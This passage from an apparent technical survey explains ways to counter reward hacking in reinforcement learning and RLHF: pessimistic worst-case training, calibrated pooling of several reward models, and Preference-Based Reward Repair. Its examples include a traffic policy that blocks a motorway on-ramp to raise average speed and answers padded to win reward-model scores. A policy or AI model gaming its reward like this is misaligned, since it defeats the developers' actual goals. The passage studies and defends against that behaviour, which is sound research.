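| Worst-case training | 5.38 | 0.84 | −0.10 |

Worst-case training nearly removed the possible loss, but the policy's worst case was still slightly below the reference policy, so the method did not guarantee an improvement here. It also gained less than ORPO on the gold reward, which the experiment treated as the true reward. On the original scale, the gold reward rose from 15.97 to 16.51 with ORPO and to 16.32 with worst-case training. A baseline that used an ensemble of reward models reached 16.12. The comparison favours ORPO somewhat, because it was run with the settings that gave the highest gold reward, which a developer wouldn't normally know.

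The method also depends on a good guess for ρ. Liu and colleagues tried a range of values and chose the one with the best worst-case result, which was 0.4 for RLHF. In a toy environment where an agent waters tomatoes, training with ρ = 0.9 gave a worst-case reward of −8.92 when they evaluated it at ρ = 0.4, compared with −1.37 for training at 0.4. They recommend a moderate value when no better estimate is available.

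### Pooling several models

Pessimism guards against errors without locating them, but a small calibration set of answers of known quality can show which models to trust. Wang, Liu and Koike-Akino (2026), in *Temper and Tilt Lead to SLOP*, use such a set to combine several models. They sample candidates from one language model and compute a weighted sum of the scores that all the models give each candidate. They then either pick the candidate with the highest sum or sample one with probability proportional to the exponential of its sum. They choose the weights that give the best results on the calibration set, and these weights can be negative.

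A negative weight goes beyond pessimism by reversing a model's ranking. In a test on multiple-choice questions about images, Wang and colleagues paired a model with an artificial reward model whose accuracy they could set. When its accuracy fell below about 40%, roughly the level of random guessing, the calibration gave it a negative weight, so a high score from it counted as evidence that an answer was wrong.

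They then pooled four small language models on school maths problems from the GSM8K benchmark, using 200 problems for calibration and 1,119 for testing. The scores were each model's average log-likelihood per token. The table gives the accuracy of the version that picks the candidate with the highest weighted sum, averaged over sample sizes from 20 to 200 candidates. The best-of-N column gives the accuracy of the most successful of several uncalibrated scores.

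| Model that writes the candidates | One sample (%) | Best-of-N (%) | Calibrated pool (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-1B | 43.7 | 59.4 | 62.8 |
| Qwen2-1.5B | 44.1 | 63.2 | 66.0 |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 63.6 | 75.5 | 76.9 |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 81.5 | 84.5 | 84.3 |

Calibration helped by one to three percentage points with the three weaker models and not at all with Phi-3.5, the strongest. Most of the improvement over a single sample came from best-of-N itself. With the weaker models, the calibrated weights relied heavily on Phi-3.5 to judge the candidates, so part of the benefit came from using a better judge.

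Pooling works best when the models make different mistakes. In a simplified calculation by Wang and colleagues, each model's evidence for the correct answer out of two follows a normal distribution. If the mean and standard deviation are both 1, a single model is right 84% of the time, and four independent models together are right 98% of the time. If the models' errors have a correlation of 0.5, four models together are right only 90% of the time, and adding more can't raise this above 92%. Reward models trained on the same comparisons are likely to share biases, such as a preference for long answers, and pooling the models would mostly preserve them.

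### Repairing the reward model

Strictly increasing rescoring leaves a faulty ranking in place. Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill (2025), in *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*, change the ranking itself. Their method, Preference-Based Reward Repair (PBRR), starts with a reward function that a person wrote by hand and adds a learned correction g:

1. Train a policy on the current reward.
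2. Ask people to compare its behaviour with that of a reference policy.
3. Fit g to all the comparisons collected so far, add it to the original reward, and repeat.

The comparisons therefore concentrate on what the current policy does, where an exploited error is most likely to show up. In one test problem, the policy controls a group of self-driving cars and has to keep traffic moving. The original reward is average speed, and the policy maximises it by blocking a motorway on-ramp so that other cars can't join. A comparison with ordinary driving reveals the problem, and g then lowers the reward for blocking the ramp.

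More than one correction to the reward can fit the same comparison. Suppose the original reward is 9 for bad behaviour and 4 for good behaviour, and a person prefers the good behaviour. Either raising the 4 above 9 or lowering the 9 below 4 would fit this preference. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues expect most exploited errors to be undeserved high rewards, so they add two terms to the usual loss for comparisons. One penalises any correction to pairs that the original reward already ranks correctly. The other penalises corrections to the preferred behaviour in pairs that it ranks wrongly, which favours lowering the 9 over raising the 4. Both terms fade over the rounds in case the expectation is wrong.

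They prove that once the policy stops changing from one round to the next, it is at least as good as the reference policy. The proof assumes noiseless judgements that reflect how far each behaviour falls short of the best possible one. It also assumes that people compare every behaviour of one policy with every behaviour of the other, and that the repaired reward agrees with all their judgements. If the policy already beats the reference policy, further comparisons may only confirm the current ranking, and the method can settle on a mediocre policy while a better one exists.

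The experiments covered traffic, pandemic restrictions, insulin doses for diabetes and the tomato-watering task, and used simulated rather than human preferences. With the available number of preference comparisons, PBRR matched or beat every alternative, including learning a reward from scratch and training on the original reward with a penalty for departing from the reference policy. Removing the two extra terms made results worse and less stable. The experiments did not include language models. The closest experiment in RLHF is by Wolf and colleagues, who retrained the reward model each round instead of learning a correction to it.

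A developer could combine repair with distribution matching, but would have to recalculate the distributions after each repair. If g lowers the scores of padded answers, it changes the reference policy's quantiles and may change the scores of the demonstrations. A target of 4 set before the repair could then be too high or too low.

Repair doesn't make a reward safe to optimise without limit either. When Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues trained new policies on the repaired rewards for longer than they had during the repair, performance held steady or improved in the traffic and pandemic tasks but eventually got worse in the insulin task.
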